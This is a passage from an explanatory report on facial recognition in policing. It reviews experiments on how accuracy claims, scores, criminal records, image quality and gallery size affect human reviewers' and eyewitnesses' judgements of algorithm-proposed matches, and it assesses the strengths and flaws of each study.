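In the first, 94 students judged 192 pairs in four blocks, one of which had no verdicts. The researchers described the system as 95% accurate in one of the other blocks, described it as 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in the last, although the same algorithm produced all the verdicts. Compared with the block without verdicts, the odds of a correct answer were 1.34 times as high with the 95% claim, 1.19 times as high with the 70% claim, and 1.36 times as high with no figure. The paper's summary highlights the last of these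 as the largest improvement, but the three conditions did not differ reliably from one another. Together with Carragher and Hancock's similar result, this suggests that showing an accuracy figure on the screen would do little to change how reviewers use a match.

Students did 19.3% better when the verdict was right than when it was wrong. Deference may not explain the whole gap, because the wrong verdicts were the algorithm's real mistakes, always on the same 14 pairs, and those pairs may be harder for people too. Carragher and Hancock avoided this problem by comparing the same pairs with and without a verdict.

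The second experiment, with 78 people recruited online, varied the share of face pairs that showed two different people (50%, 10% or 5%). Overall accuracy did not clearly change, but the evidence on accuracy is weak because the 5% block had only two such pairs out of 40. When these pairs were rare, participants were more inclined to answer "same", although nobody had told them the proportions. A police reviewer whose software is nearly always right could develop the same bias without noticing.

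In the third experiment, 75 people saw either a plain verdict or a verdict with a similarity rating. The ratings improved overall performance only marginally and made people more certain of their answers, but did not help them reject wrong verdicts. Carragher and Hancock had also found no reliable benefit from adding a score. Making reviewers more certain without helping them catch errors is bad for the police, because a more confident reviewer may give an investigator less reason to look for other evidence.

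In all three experiments, the average participant again failed to beat the algorithm, although some individuals did. In the first, 30 of the 94 students scored higher than the system in the block where they had no help. A system that is more accurate than the average person can still be less accurate than a skilled one, although some of these students were probably lucky, since each block had only 48 pairs.

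### Averaging separate judgements

All the experiments that displayed verdicts recruited students or members of the public, and none set out to test police officers or professional face reviewers. Professionals might be more careful because their mistakes have consequences, but they might also follow the software more because trust grows with use. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, after only 40 pairs, 14 of the 30 people who had distrusted the system said it had helped them.

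*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) did include professionals, but its participants did not see the system's verdict. The researchers analysed answers from 73 people: 27 forensic face examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people who had attended a meeting on facial identification. Each person had 30 seconds per pair to rate 84 pairs of faces from 1 (sure they were the same person) to 5 (sure they were different people). The researchers then converted an algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged each person's rating with the algorithm's.

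Averaging works because the algorithm and the examiner make partly different mistakes and because each rating also shows the level of confidence. Suppose an algorithm rates photos of two different people 2.6, just on the "same" side of the midpoint, and an examiner rates them 4.5. The average, 3.55, is correctly on the "different" side. If the examiner had seen the word "same" first, she might have rated the pair 3.5, and the average would have been 3.05, only just above the midpoint.

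The benefit of averaging shrank as the gap in accuracy between the person and the machine grew, with a correlation of −0.90. Phillips and colleagues used the same measure of accuracy as Towler and colleagues did for examiners and super-recognisers, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging tended to help when the gap was no more than 0.092. With a machine that scored 0.947, a person who scored 0.855 could still improve the result, but most people who scored lower made it worse.

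This suggests averaging a person's ratings with the machine's if the person falls within that range, and otherwise using the machine's alone. Applied to all 73 people, this rule gave an average accuracy of 0.969, better than the machine alone. Averaging everybody's ratings with the machine's gave similar results for the typical person. The selective rule's main advantage was that the least accurate people no longer lowered the machine's accuracy.

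The figure of 0.092 comes from the same data the researchers used to test the rule, so it probably looks a little better than it would with new reviewers. A second test showed the same pattern with an even wider range, which suggests the right cut-off depends on the images and the algorithm. A force would have to test its staff and its software on pictures like those it searches.

Reviewers also can't improve on a machine that makes no mistakes, and Carragher and Hancock's algorithm classified every pair from the same test correctly. Averaging is more promising for difficult images such as CCTV stills, unless the face is so small that the reviewer is close to guessing and probably too inaccurate, compared with the machine, to help.

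Averaging also needs an exception for obvious errors. If the algorithm gives two faces the highest possible score for being the same person and the reviewer gives them the lowest, the average is the midpoint of the scale, even if the reviewer has noticed that one is a man and the other a woman, as in two of the London alerts. Carragher and Hancock therefore argue that reviewers under any such system would still need a way to flag an egregious error.

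Police could adopt the most useful part of this method without averaging anything. An operator could rate each candidate before seeing its rank or score, and the investigator could rate them before learning the operator's decisions. The ratings would still not be fully independent of the software, which picked the candidates. The force could also mix in faces that the software had scored below the threshold, to stop reviewers from treating a face's appearance on the screen as a "same" verdict. It could then easily identify reviewers who often accepted those faces.

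## A simulated police search with random scores

Asking operators to rate candidates before they see the scores helps only if the scores would otherwise influence them. The experiments on face pairs showed that a single word, "same" or "different", can change people's answers. But a police search may return several faces, each with a score and details from police records. Psychologists at Towson University in Maryland tested whether that information affects how people see the faces and which one they choose.

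In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners in two simulated searches. Each search included a surveillance image of a robbery suspect from a real investigation and photographs of three men whom a facial recognition program had supposedly returned. With no time limit, participants rated each man's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked one as the robber or answered "none of them".

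In one search, the candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, each had a short biographical note. One man had previous convictions for similar crimes, another was in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and notes at random.

In a real search, the face with the highest score usually also looks the most like the suspect, so a reviewer who picks it may be following the score or judging the faces well. Assigning the scores at random separates these explanations. Each face had a score of 98 for about a third of the participants, so differences in how much the three men resembled the suspect should roughly cancel out across the group. If participants still found the man with the 98 more similar, his actual resemblance could not explain it.

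His position on the page could have affected the choice, however, because the candidate with 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third. Police software usually ranks candidates by score too, so real reviewers also see the highest score first, but the experiment doesn't show whether a force should hide the scores or shuffle the faces. The biographical search avoids this problem because the faces stayed in the same order and only the notes moved.

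None of the candidates was the culprit. The researchers had found lookalikes through Google image searches and presumed they were innocent. Every pick was therefore a mistake. In the search with scores, 74% of participants picked someone, compared with 57% in the search with biographies. Because the culprit was absent, a high score could only mislead participants, so the experiment cannot show how often a real score would help a reviewer find the culprit.

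### Scores changed the ratings, and a criminal record changed the choices

| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | People who picked him | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 38 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 35 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 37 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 43 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 22 | 26.2% |
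| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 19 | 22.6% |

Participants rated the man with the highest score about one point more similar to the suspect than the man with the lowest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 15.84, p < 0.001). Yet they picked the three men almost equally often (χ² = 0.13, p = 0.938). This is odd, because people would be expected to pick the face they had rated highest. Perhaps seeing a large number next to the rating scale raised people's ratings without changing what they thought of the face, but the experiment did not test this.

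Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both scores and biographies impeded identification. For scores, this conclusion goes beyond their results, which show an effect only on ratings. Scores may still have had a modest effect on choices that the experiment didn't detect. With 110 people picking someone, the true share choosing the man with a score of 98 could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 44%.

The biographies had nearly the opposite effect, affecting picks more clearly than similarity ratings. Their overall influence on the ratings fell just short of statistical significance (F = 2.88, p = 0.058), although people did rate the man with convictions as more similar than the Coast Guard veteran (p = 0.028). But the man with convictions received just over half of the picks, compared with a third in an even split. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 experiments (χ²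 = 12.21, p = 0.002).

The 22 people who picked the man in prison accused someone who could not have committed the robbery. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that these people noticed he had been in prison but missed the dates, so a note that should have cleared him may have made him look guilty.

We can't conclude from these searches that a criminal record influences reviewers more than a score does. The men in the search with scores were all white and those in the search with biographies were all Black, while 69% of the participants were white. People tend to find faces of another ethnicity harder to match, and outside information can influence harder judgements more. The scores were also all fairly high, so participants may have thought that even 84 was a good match.

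### What fingerprint examiners did

The effect of the biographical notes is an example of contextual bias, in which information irrelevant to a comparison changes its result. A robbery conviction may make a man more likely to have committed another robbery, but it does not affect how closely his face resembles the one in the video.

Much of the evidence for contextual bias comes from fingerprints. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had matched a pair of prints in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague showed each examiner their own pair again but said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. The examiners did not know that this was the experiment they had agreed to take part in months before.

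Although the researchers had told them to ignore the story, only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts who had not heard the story confirmed that all five pairs matched. But the five examiners did not re-examine their prints without the story, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the changes, though probably not three complete reversals out of five. The story was also unusually strong, and it pushed the examiners towards missing a correct match rather than accusing an innocent person.

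Stewart and Kukucka also cite a related experiment by two of the same researchers, which gave examiners information they might well hear in an ordinary case. Examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements when told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

Fingerprint databases, like face searches, return ranked lists of candidates. Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners for their study *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*. In the first of three experiments, the examiners reviewed 3,680 lists of 10 or 20 prints. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at or near the top or bottom.

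Examiners spent longest on the matching print when it was at the top of the list. Overall, its position made no clear difference to how often they missed it, but examiners who worked quickly were more likely to miss it when it was lower down. Examiners identified a wrong print as the match 49 times, mostly one of the first two on the list. The researchers thought 37 of these errors might be accidental clicks, because the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list, but the other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

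Position may not explain all of those mistakes, since the software puts the most similar prints first. Dror and Wertheim point out that examiners made some wrong identifications when the true match was lower on the same list, and they take this as evidence that position mattered. But a wrong print near the top could still have been a very close lookalike. In the other two experiments, spreading the scores further apart had no clear overall effect on how often examiners missed a match.

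### How far the result reaches

The Towson participants were recruited from an online panel and paid $2.65 each. Their answers could not get anyone arrested, and they saw only one search of each kind, so they could not learn whether the scores were reliable. Many were also not paying close attention. When they were tested on six statements about what they had seen, only 21 of the 149 made no more than one mistake. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone else, but decided to keep them.

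A peer reviewer of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* objected to this decision and to drawing conclusions about forensic work from untrained people. Careless participants make the size of an effect harder to estimate, but the researchers assigned the notes at random, so carelessness alone would not lead people to favour the man with convictions. It probably made the effect look smaller than it was, which makes the objection about attention less serious.

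The objection about training matters more. The reviewer pointed out that forensic examiners compare faces feature by feature, often over long periods, and make more cautious decisions than untrained people. The fingerprint experiments also suggest that professionals accuse fewer innocent people. Even counting the possible slips, Dror and Wertheim's examiners made about one wrong identification for every 75 lists, while three-quarters of the Towson participants picked an innocent man when shown scores. The comparison favors the examiners, though, because their lists came from a database of only about 3,000 sets of prints, which would contain few close lookalikes.

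But cautious reviewers can still be biased. Experienced fingerprint examiners reversed their own decisions after hearing a story about the prints. Stewart and Kukucka cite another study in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students. Many people who run face searches are also not specialists. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

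Real searches could also produce stronger bias than the simulated ones. Only one of the candidates in the simulation had an average similarity rating above the midpoint of the scale, but a search of millions of photographs returns much closer lookalikes. Higher stakes might make a reviewer more careful, but pressure to solve a serious crime might make her more willing to accept a likely face.

Another experiment included the culprit half the time. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people short CCTV-style videos, each followed by a photograph. Before seeing the photograph, participants read that a super-recogniser had judged it a match, that one had judged it a non-match, or that none had seen it.

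| Photograph shows | Told "match" | Told nothing | Told "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the video | 84% correct | 82% | 76% |
| Somebody else | 76% correct | 79% | 83% |

A wrong "no match" clearly made people miss more culprits, and a correct one helped them reject innocent people. Accuracy was three percentage points lower after a wrong "match", but that difference could be due to chance. Participants had to remember the face from the video, so the results may differ for reviewers who can compare the two images side by side.

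Curley and colleagues conclude that being good at recognising faces does not protect against bias. Their evidence is weak, because scores on their face recognition test did not predict overall accuracy in the experiment, and only one participant scored highly enough to count as a super-recogniser.

### What to hide from a reviewer, and for how long

There is a strong case for hiding candidates' biographies from reviewers, because a person's past cannot help a reviewer compare two faces. If a reviewer accepts a doubtful match because the candidate has robbery convictions, and the investigator then treats those convictions as support for the match, the same convictions count twice. Reviewers will know that everyone in the British national gallery has been in police custody, but they do not need to know why. The investigator should still receive the full record afterwards, especially if it shows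 that the candidate was in prison at the time of the crime.

Scores are a harder case, because real ones contain information that the random ones at Towson did not. Suppose a certain score comes up for the culprit in 80% of searches when he is in the gallery, and for a lookalike in 2% of searches when he is not. The score is then 40 times as likely in the first case as in the second, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 40. If the culprit had an even chance of being in the gallery, the match has about a 98% probability of being right. If he had a one-in-ten chance, the probability is still about 82%, so an investigator who ignored the score would be ignoring good evidence.

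Forensic scientists already do similar calculations with fingerprints. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation method* describes methods developed at the Netherlands Forensic Institute for turning a search system's scores into likelihood ratios, which could help examiners who are unsure about a comparison. For faces, forensic scientists would have to calculate the ratios from searches of the gallery that police use.

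Even a useful score can be hidden while the reviewer compares the faces. If she has seen the score, her judgment that they match may partly reflect it, and an investigator who treats the two as separate evidence will be too confident.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest two ways to prevent this. The more cautious is to hide the scores and biographies completely and shuffle the candidates. The other is to hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then reveal them and record any change she makes. This is a form of linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners judge the evidence before they see potentially biasing information. It seems better for scores, since it keeps the information and shows how much difference it made. But some reviewers may be reluctant to change an answer they have just written down, even when the score gives them good reason to.

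Shuffling the candidates could lead reviewers to miss more true matches. This happened in Dror and Wertheim's second experiment when the prints no longer followed the software's ranking, but not in their third. Those examiners did not know that the order had changed and may have relied on it, so the result might be different for reviewers who knew that the list was shuffled. A reviewer with 100 unranked candidates would have to study all of them with equal care, so a sensible compromise would be for the software to use its scores to choose a short list and then shuffle only those faces.

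Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding faces of people who could not be the culprit, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. Picking one of these faces would always be a mistake, so a force could keep a running estimate of its reviewers' errors on real cases. However, each added face would also give reviewers another chance to overlook the culprit.

The Dutch national police already hide some of this information from their fingerprint examiners. They remove names and irrelevant case details from the candidate list but still display the score, according to Gibb and Riemen (2023) in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. The force was considering removing the score and shuffling the list, partly because examiners who usually find the match at the top may pay less attention to the prints below it. Gibb and Riemen wanted more research first on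 how these changes would affect examiners' work.

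## False matches from newer algorithms and poor images

Hiding the scores may stop the software from swaying a reviewer, but it does not help her tell apart two strangers who look alike. Lookalikes may become the usual false matches as software improves. Weak systems sometimes match people who are obviously different, but a better algorithm or a stricter threshold removes most of those mistakes, and the few that remain are likely to involve very similar faces.

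*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) predicted that false matches by the best systems would be rare and much harder for people to detect. When the software instead misses the right person, there is often a visible cause, such as a mask or an injury, that a reviewer can allow for. If the prediction is right, human review is weakest against the false matches that the best systems still make.

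### Lookalikes at three levels of strictness

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They used four commercial algorithms, labelled A to D. Each algorithm has its own scoring scale, so the researchers set the thresholds by false match rate. Using passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people, they found the score that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would reach, and did the same for one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. At every threshold, each algorithm missed no more than about 1% of true matches.

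The four thresholds define three bands of false matches. From each band, the researchers took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs of different people, excluding twins. They added three pairs of the same person per algorithm. Some pairs came up for more than one algorithm, so the total was 39 pairs.

The reviewers were 801 untrained volunteers. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, with no time limit and without seeing a score or verdict. The table shows how often they mistook two different people for the same person. The rates for the individual algorithms are approximations derived from the sensitivity and criterion the paper reports.

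| Algorithm | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

The prediction held, although most of the change came in the strictest band. Volunteers caught about 91% of the false matches in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest, so the share they missed more than doubled. The paper's discussion incorrectly says that detection fell by more than half.

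Sensitivity, the ability to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. The criterion also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, which Edakoth and colleagues interpret as volunteers leaning less towards "different" in the strictest band. That is doubtful, because the volunteers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band a pair came from. The researchers also used one set of same-person pairs to calculate the criterion for all three bands, so it was bound to fall when volunteers accepted more lookalikes. A simpler explanation is that the faces in the strictest band were more alike.

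These findings give police no reason to loosen their thresholds. Out of a million comparisons between different people, a threshold of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches. If reviewers make mistakes at the rates in the bottom row, and also accept the single closest pair, which was beyond the range of the experiment, they accept about 89 of those matches. At a threshold of one in 100,000, they see only ten false matches and accept about three. They accept a larger share of the false matches they see (29% instead of 9%), but about 97% fewer in total. The true error rates are probably lower in every band, because the researchers chose the closest lookalikes in each.

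Police searches use a stricter threshold than even the strictest band. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the British database algorithm at a threshold of 0.80, it returned a wrong candidate in 2.7% of searches of about 180,000 photographs, or roughly one false match in seven million comparisons. A stranger who passes that threshold is probably a closer lookalike than any the volunteers saw. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on such faces, but their set of photographs was too small to test this.

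### Whether some algorithms are easier to check

In the strictest band, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many of algorithm C's false matches as algorithm A's, although the two algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people can catch them.

The idea is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four algorithms is thin. Each figure in the strictest band comes from only three pairs of faces, and some pairs appeared in two algorithms' sets. About 200 people judged each set, so the estimates are precise for those pairs but not for the many other false matches each algorithm could produce. One unusually similar pair could explain much of algorithm C's result. A police force choosing between two systems would need to show its reviewers many more false matches from each.

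The experiment also compared different levels of strictness, not old and new algorithms. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clothier and others, *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?*, as evidence that newer algorithms can make human review harder. But close lookalikes were already a problem in 2015, when White and colleagues found that the passport officers they tested were wrong on about half of their candidate lists.

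A police reviewer might do better or worse than these volunteers. Trained examiners would probably catch more errors. But the volunteers did not see the software's result, and earlier experiments found that people accept more pairs of different people when they are shown a "same" result. Nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may also have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different". They failed to recognise a third of the same-person pairs, counting "not sure" as a failure, so their caution would have made the police miss many correct leads.

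Standard tests may make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Edakoth and colleagues cite sensitivity scores between 1.64 and 1.75 for people taking short versions of the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, compared with 1.24 in their own strictest band. A force that chose its operators with the Glasgow test would be testing them on easier faces than those its software is likely to get wrong.

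### What poor images do to the software

The photographs in that experiment were all sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. A CCTV still may be blurred, unevenly lit and taken from an angle. How this affects the search results depends on whether the search has a similarity threshold.

For *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) blurred or shrank custody photographs and searched for each person in a gallery of older photographs. The gallery always included the right person, and the search always returned the top-ranked face. Degrading a photograph lowered its similarity score against the person's own pictures but hardly changed its scores against strangers, so strangers began to rank first.

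When researchers shrank the probe images from 224 pixels across to 28, the widely used open-source algorithm ArcFace ranked the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women. At the heaviest blur, it did so in just over 1% of searches for women. On these poor images, the error rate differed much more between men and women than between Black and white people.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They generated 50,000 artificial faces so that they could vary contrast, brightness, motion blur, resolution or head angle one at a time. In each run, the ArcFace algorithm compared 167 altered faces with a gallery of 167 faces, which included 83 of the same people. They repeated this 256 times with different samples.

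False matches were most common when images were close to their original quality and mostly became rarer as it declined, although low contrast or too much brightness could produce many. Missed matches became more common as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. The highest rate of missed matches was about 20 times the highest rate of false ones. The paper's discussion says both kinds of error rise as images get worse, but its results contradict this for false matches.

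The two studies disagree mostly because Cuellar and colleagues used a fixed score threshold and Bhatta and colleagues used none. A poor image lowers the right person's score. When that score fell below the threshold, the search missed him, whereas the search without a threshold ranked a stranger first.

Cuellar and colleagues also found that false matches tended to be more common for Black people, particularly Black women, and that white men often had the fewest. These gaps narrowed as the images got worse, but the gaps in missed matches widened. The software generally missed matches more often for Black and Asian women. The size of the gaps is uncertain, because another program assigned a race to each artificial face and labelled only about 5% of them Black.

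Their paper argues that, even on the worst images, facial recognition is much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. It gives example false positive rates of 0.0001% for facial recognition and 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. But the facial recognition rate comes from good photographs and applies to a single comparison of two faces. At that rate, a search of 19 million photographs would return about 19 wrong people. An investigator therefore can't conclude from these rates that a match from a database search is stronger evidence than a fingerprint match.

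### Lowering the threshold to get a lead

A force that gets no results from poor images may be tempted to lower its threshold. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested what happens then. They shrank custody photographs of Black men until only about five pixels separated the eyes. They then compared three ways of deciding whether to accept the top-ranked face:

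- a threshold set in advance on sharp images
- a threshold retuned for these very poor images, which police could not do precisely because it requires knowing the right answers
- no threshold, but a rule that ten separately trained versions of one algorithm must all rank the same man first

The table applies the paper's results for a gallery of 12,926 men, with two photographs of each, to the invented mix of 4,000 searches for people in the gallery and 6,000 for people outside it. The table shows ranges because the paper gives only a range for how often the top-ranked man was the right one.

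| Rule | Right leads | Wrong leads | Share of leads wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on sharp images | 36 | About 0 | About 0% |
| Threshold retuned for very poor images | 1,700–2,160 | 2,510–2,970 | 54–64% |
| All ten versions agree | 1,280–1,310 | 110–140 | 8–10% |

When applied to poor images, a match threshold set on sharp ones protects innocent people, but only because it rejects almost everyone, including culprits. Retuning the threshold recovers many of those culprits, but more than half of the resulting leads are wrong. The reviewer then has to separate the correct leads from the wrong ones using the same tiny face image that the software used.

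Requiring the ten versions of the algorithm to agree misses some culprits but removes about 95% of wrong leads. For very poor images, this may be a better safeguard than asking a reviewer to look more carefully. On sharp images, it did worse than a threshold, wrongly accepting about 6% of searches for men who were not in the gallery, compared with 0.2% for the threshold. Pangelinan and colleagues warn that in a much larger gallery, all the versions might agree on the same lookalike more often. The versions differed only in how their training began, and the researchers did not test whether more varied algorithms would work better.

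### What people can see in a small face

*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) tested people on similarly small faces. The researchers asked 100 students and university employees to judge 320 pairs of custody photographs, using ArcFace's scores to choose difficult pairs. One photograph in each pair was sharp, and the researchers had reduced the other until the eyes were between 30 and five pixels apart. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "yes", "probably yes", "unsure", "probably not" or "no". The researchers also ran ArcFace on the same pairs, with a fixed threshold.

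| Pixels between the eyes | People correct, same person | People correct, different people | People correct, all pairs | Certainty | ArcFace correct, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

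The 35.9% does not show that people did worse than a coin toss when they chose an answer. The paper puts chance at 50% because half of the pairs showed the same person, but that baseline only suits someone who always answers "same" or "different". The researchers appear to have counted "unsure" as not correct, and they recorded "unsure" for anyone who ran out of time. A participant who reasonably answered "unsure" to every five-pixel face would then have scored zero.

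The researchers calculated certainty by counting a "yes" or "no" as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and an "unsure" as zero, then averaging the scores. A certainty of 77% therefore does not mean that people expected to be right 77% of the time, and it is not directly comparable with an accuracy of 50.7%.

Together, the two figures show roughly how accurate people were when they gave a definite answer. At five pixels, certainty was 70.7%, so at most 29.3% of answers were "unsure". People who gave a definite answer were therefore right at most 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing. At ten pixels, the same calculation puts their accuracy between 50.7% and 65.8%. Some of them may still have seen useful differences, but not enough to support an arrest.

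ArcFace was right on at least 95% of the pairs with ten or more pixels between the eyes, far more often than the participants. An ordinary reviewer's agreement or disagreement with good software about a face that small is therefore only weak evidence of whether the software is right. However, this test used single pairs, not searches of a large gallery.

At five pixels, ArcFace did even worse than the participants, wrongly matching about two-thirds of the pairs that showed different people. This is surprising because in the other studies, very poor images mainly caused software with a fixed threshold to miss the right person. Only 32 pairs showed different people, so the result may be weak evidence about algorithms in general.

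### Confidence as a warning

Participants' certainty fell with their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96 across the five resolutions. But from the largest faces to the smallest, certainty fell by less than nine percentage points while accuracy fell by 30. Participants also answered faster on the smallest faces, taking an average of 4.5 seconds compared with 5.8 for the largest. An operator who feels only slightly less sure than usual may therefore be looking at an image with almost no useful information.

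Specialists may be better at recognising when an image is too poor to judge. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test by Norell and others in which 17 forensic experts were right on 94–99% of the best images and 45–54% of the worst. The experts' certainty was closely related to image quality, particularly when the two pictures showed the same person. Low confidence was a more useful warning from the experts than from the ordinary participants, but the experts were no more accurate on the worst images than the ordinary participants were on small faces.

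Hesitation is also somewhat informative when the photographs are sharp. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers were less often absolutely certain that two faces were different when the lookalikes came from the strictest band. An operator who hesitates over a clear image may be noticing a real difference, or may be looking at the right person ten years older. She could record her doubt for the investigator instead of having to answer yes or no.

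A force that rejects images with too few pixels between the eyes has to choose a minimum. According to US forensic guidance cited by Merino and colleagues, face recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels. A minimum of 30 would exclude every image on which people were close to guessing, but at that size participants still failed to give the right answer on a third of the difficult pairs. Forces would need to set the minimum by testing their own reviewers, and to let reviewers answer that an image is too poor to compare.

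## Eyewitness line-ups built on a search result

When an image is too poor to show whether a match is right, an investigator may turn to an eyewitness, often by showing her a photo line-up that includes the software's candidate. If she picks him, her identification and the software's match can both be wrong for the same reason, even though they seem to be separate pieces of evidence, because both depend on what his face looks like.

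An American witness usually sees six photographs, either together or one at a time. One shows the suspect and the other five show fillers, people the police know are innocent. British line-ups commonly have nine faces, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025).

Fillers protect an innocent suspect by giving a mistaken witness other people to choose. Suppose a phone record leads police investigating a robbery to an innocent man, and the witness picks someone from a line-up of him and five fillers. If the fillers fit her memory of the robber as well as he does, the chance that she picks him is about one in six. If she picks a filler instead, the police know at once that she is wrong.

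Witnesses often pick the wrong person from a line-up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* reports that, across 6,734 real line-ups, witnesses picked the suspect in about 41%, a filler in 24% and nobody in 35%. At least 37% of the witnesses who picked somebody were wrong.

### How a face search defeats the fillers

If the robber is not in the gallery, a search without a threshold still returns the stranger whose face is most like his. Police then look for five fillers who fit the witness's description, perhaps a man in his twenties with a short beard. All six men fit the description, but software chose only the stranger, out of millions, for his resemblance to the robber. A witness who compares each face with her memory has a reason to pick the stranger, even if she remembers the robber well.

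Moy (2021), in *Facing Injustice*, warned that a witness might be unable to tell such a lookalike from the real culprit. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of slides, compares face matches with fingerprint matches. The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid bombing by a fingerprint, but there was no particular reason for him to look like the bomber. A witness to the bombing could therefore have provided a separate check on the fingerprint match, which a witness cannot do for a face match.

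The problem is older than facial recognition software. Fitzgerald points out that police also find suspects by their appearance when they use a composite sketch or when a victim thinks she has seen her attacker in the street. A face search makes the problem worse because it compares the culprit's image with far more strangers than anyone could meet.

The algorithm and the operator have usually both chosen the suspect for his resemblance to the person in the searched image before the witness sees the line-up. Garvie (2023) describes their task as similar to an eyewitness's, since they too select a match from an array of photographs.

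### A line-up experiment with three galleries

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) studied line-ups in which the suspect is an innocent person whom the software ranked first. They tested whether witnesses pick that person more often when the search covered a larger gallery. In the title of their paper, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, "rank-one" means the image that the software puts first, and "non-mated" means that the image shows somebody other than the person in the probe image.

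The researchers used police booking photographs of Black men. They chose eight men to play the culprit and searched for each one in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs, none of which showed him. The top-ranked face from each search became an innocent suspect. The fillers were also fairly similar to the culprit, ranking 21st to 25th in the gallery of 5,000. For each culprit, the researchers used the same fillers with every suspect.

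The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student studied a photograph of the culprit, then sorted eight more photographs into those that showed him and those that did not. After a one-minute break, the student saw six line-up photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Each student did this for six culprits. For comparison, some of the line-ups contained a different photograph of the culprit.

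| Suspect in the line-up | Students chose the suspect | Students chose a filler | Students chose nobody | Average for each filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 2.9% |
| Innocent man from gallery of 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 6.4% |
| Innocent man from gallery of 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 6.8% |
| Innocent man from gallery of 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 8.5% |

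With the largest gallery, students chose the innocent suspect more than twice as often as with the two smaller ones, and more than twice as often as they chose the average filler. With the smaller galleries, they chose him only slightly more often than a filler.

Increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 photographs made almost no difference, but increasing it to 25,000 made a large one. The average similarity score also rose more in the second step, from 0.25 to 0.41, than in the first, from 0.18 to 0.25. But only six innocent men represented the largest gallery, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could have greatly affected the result.

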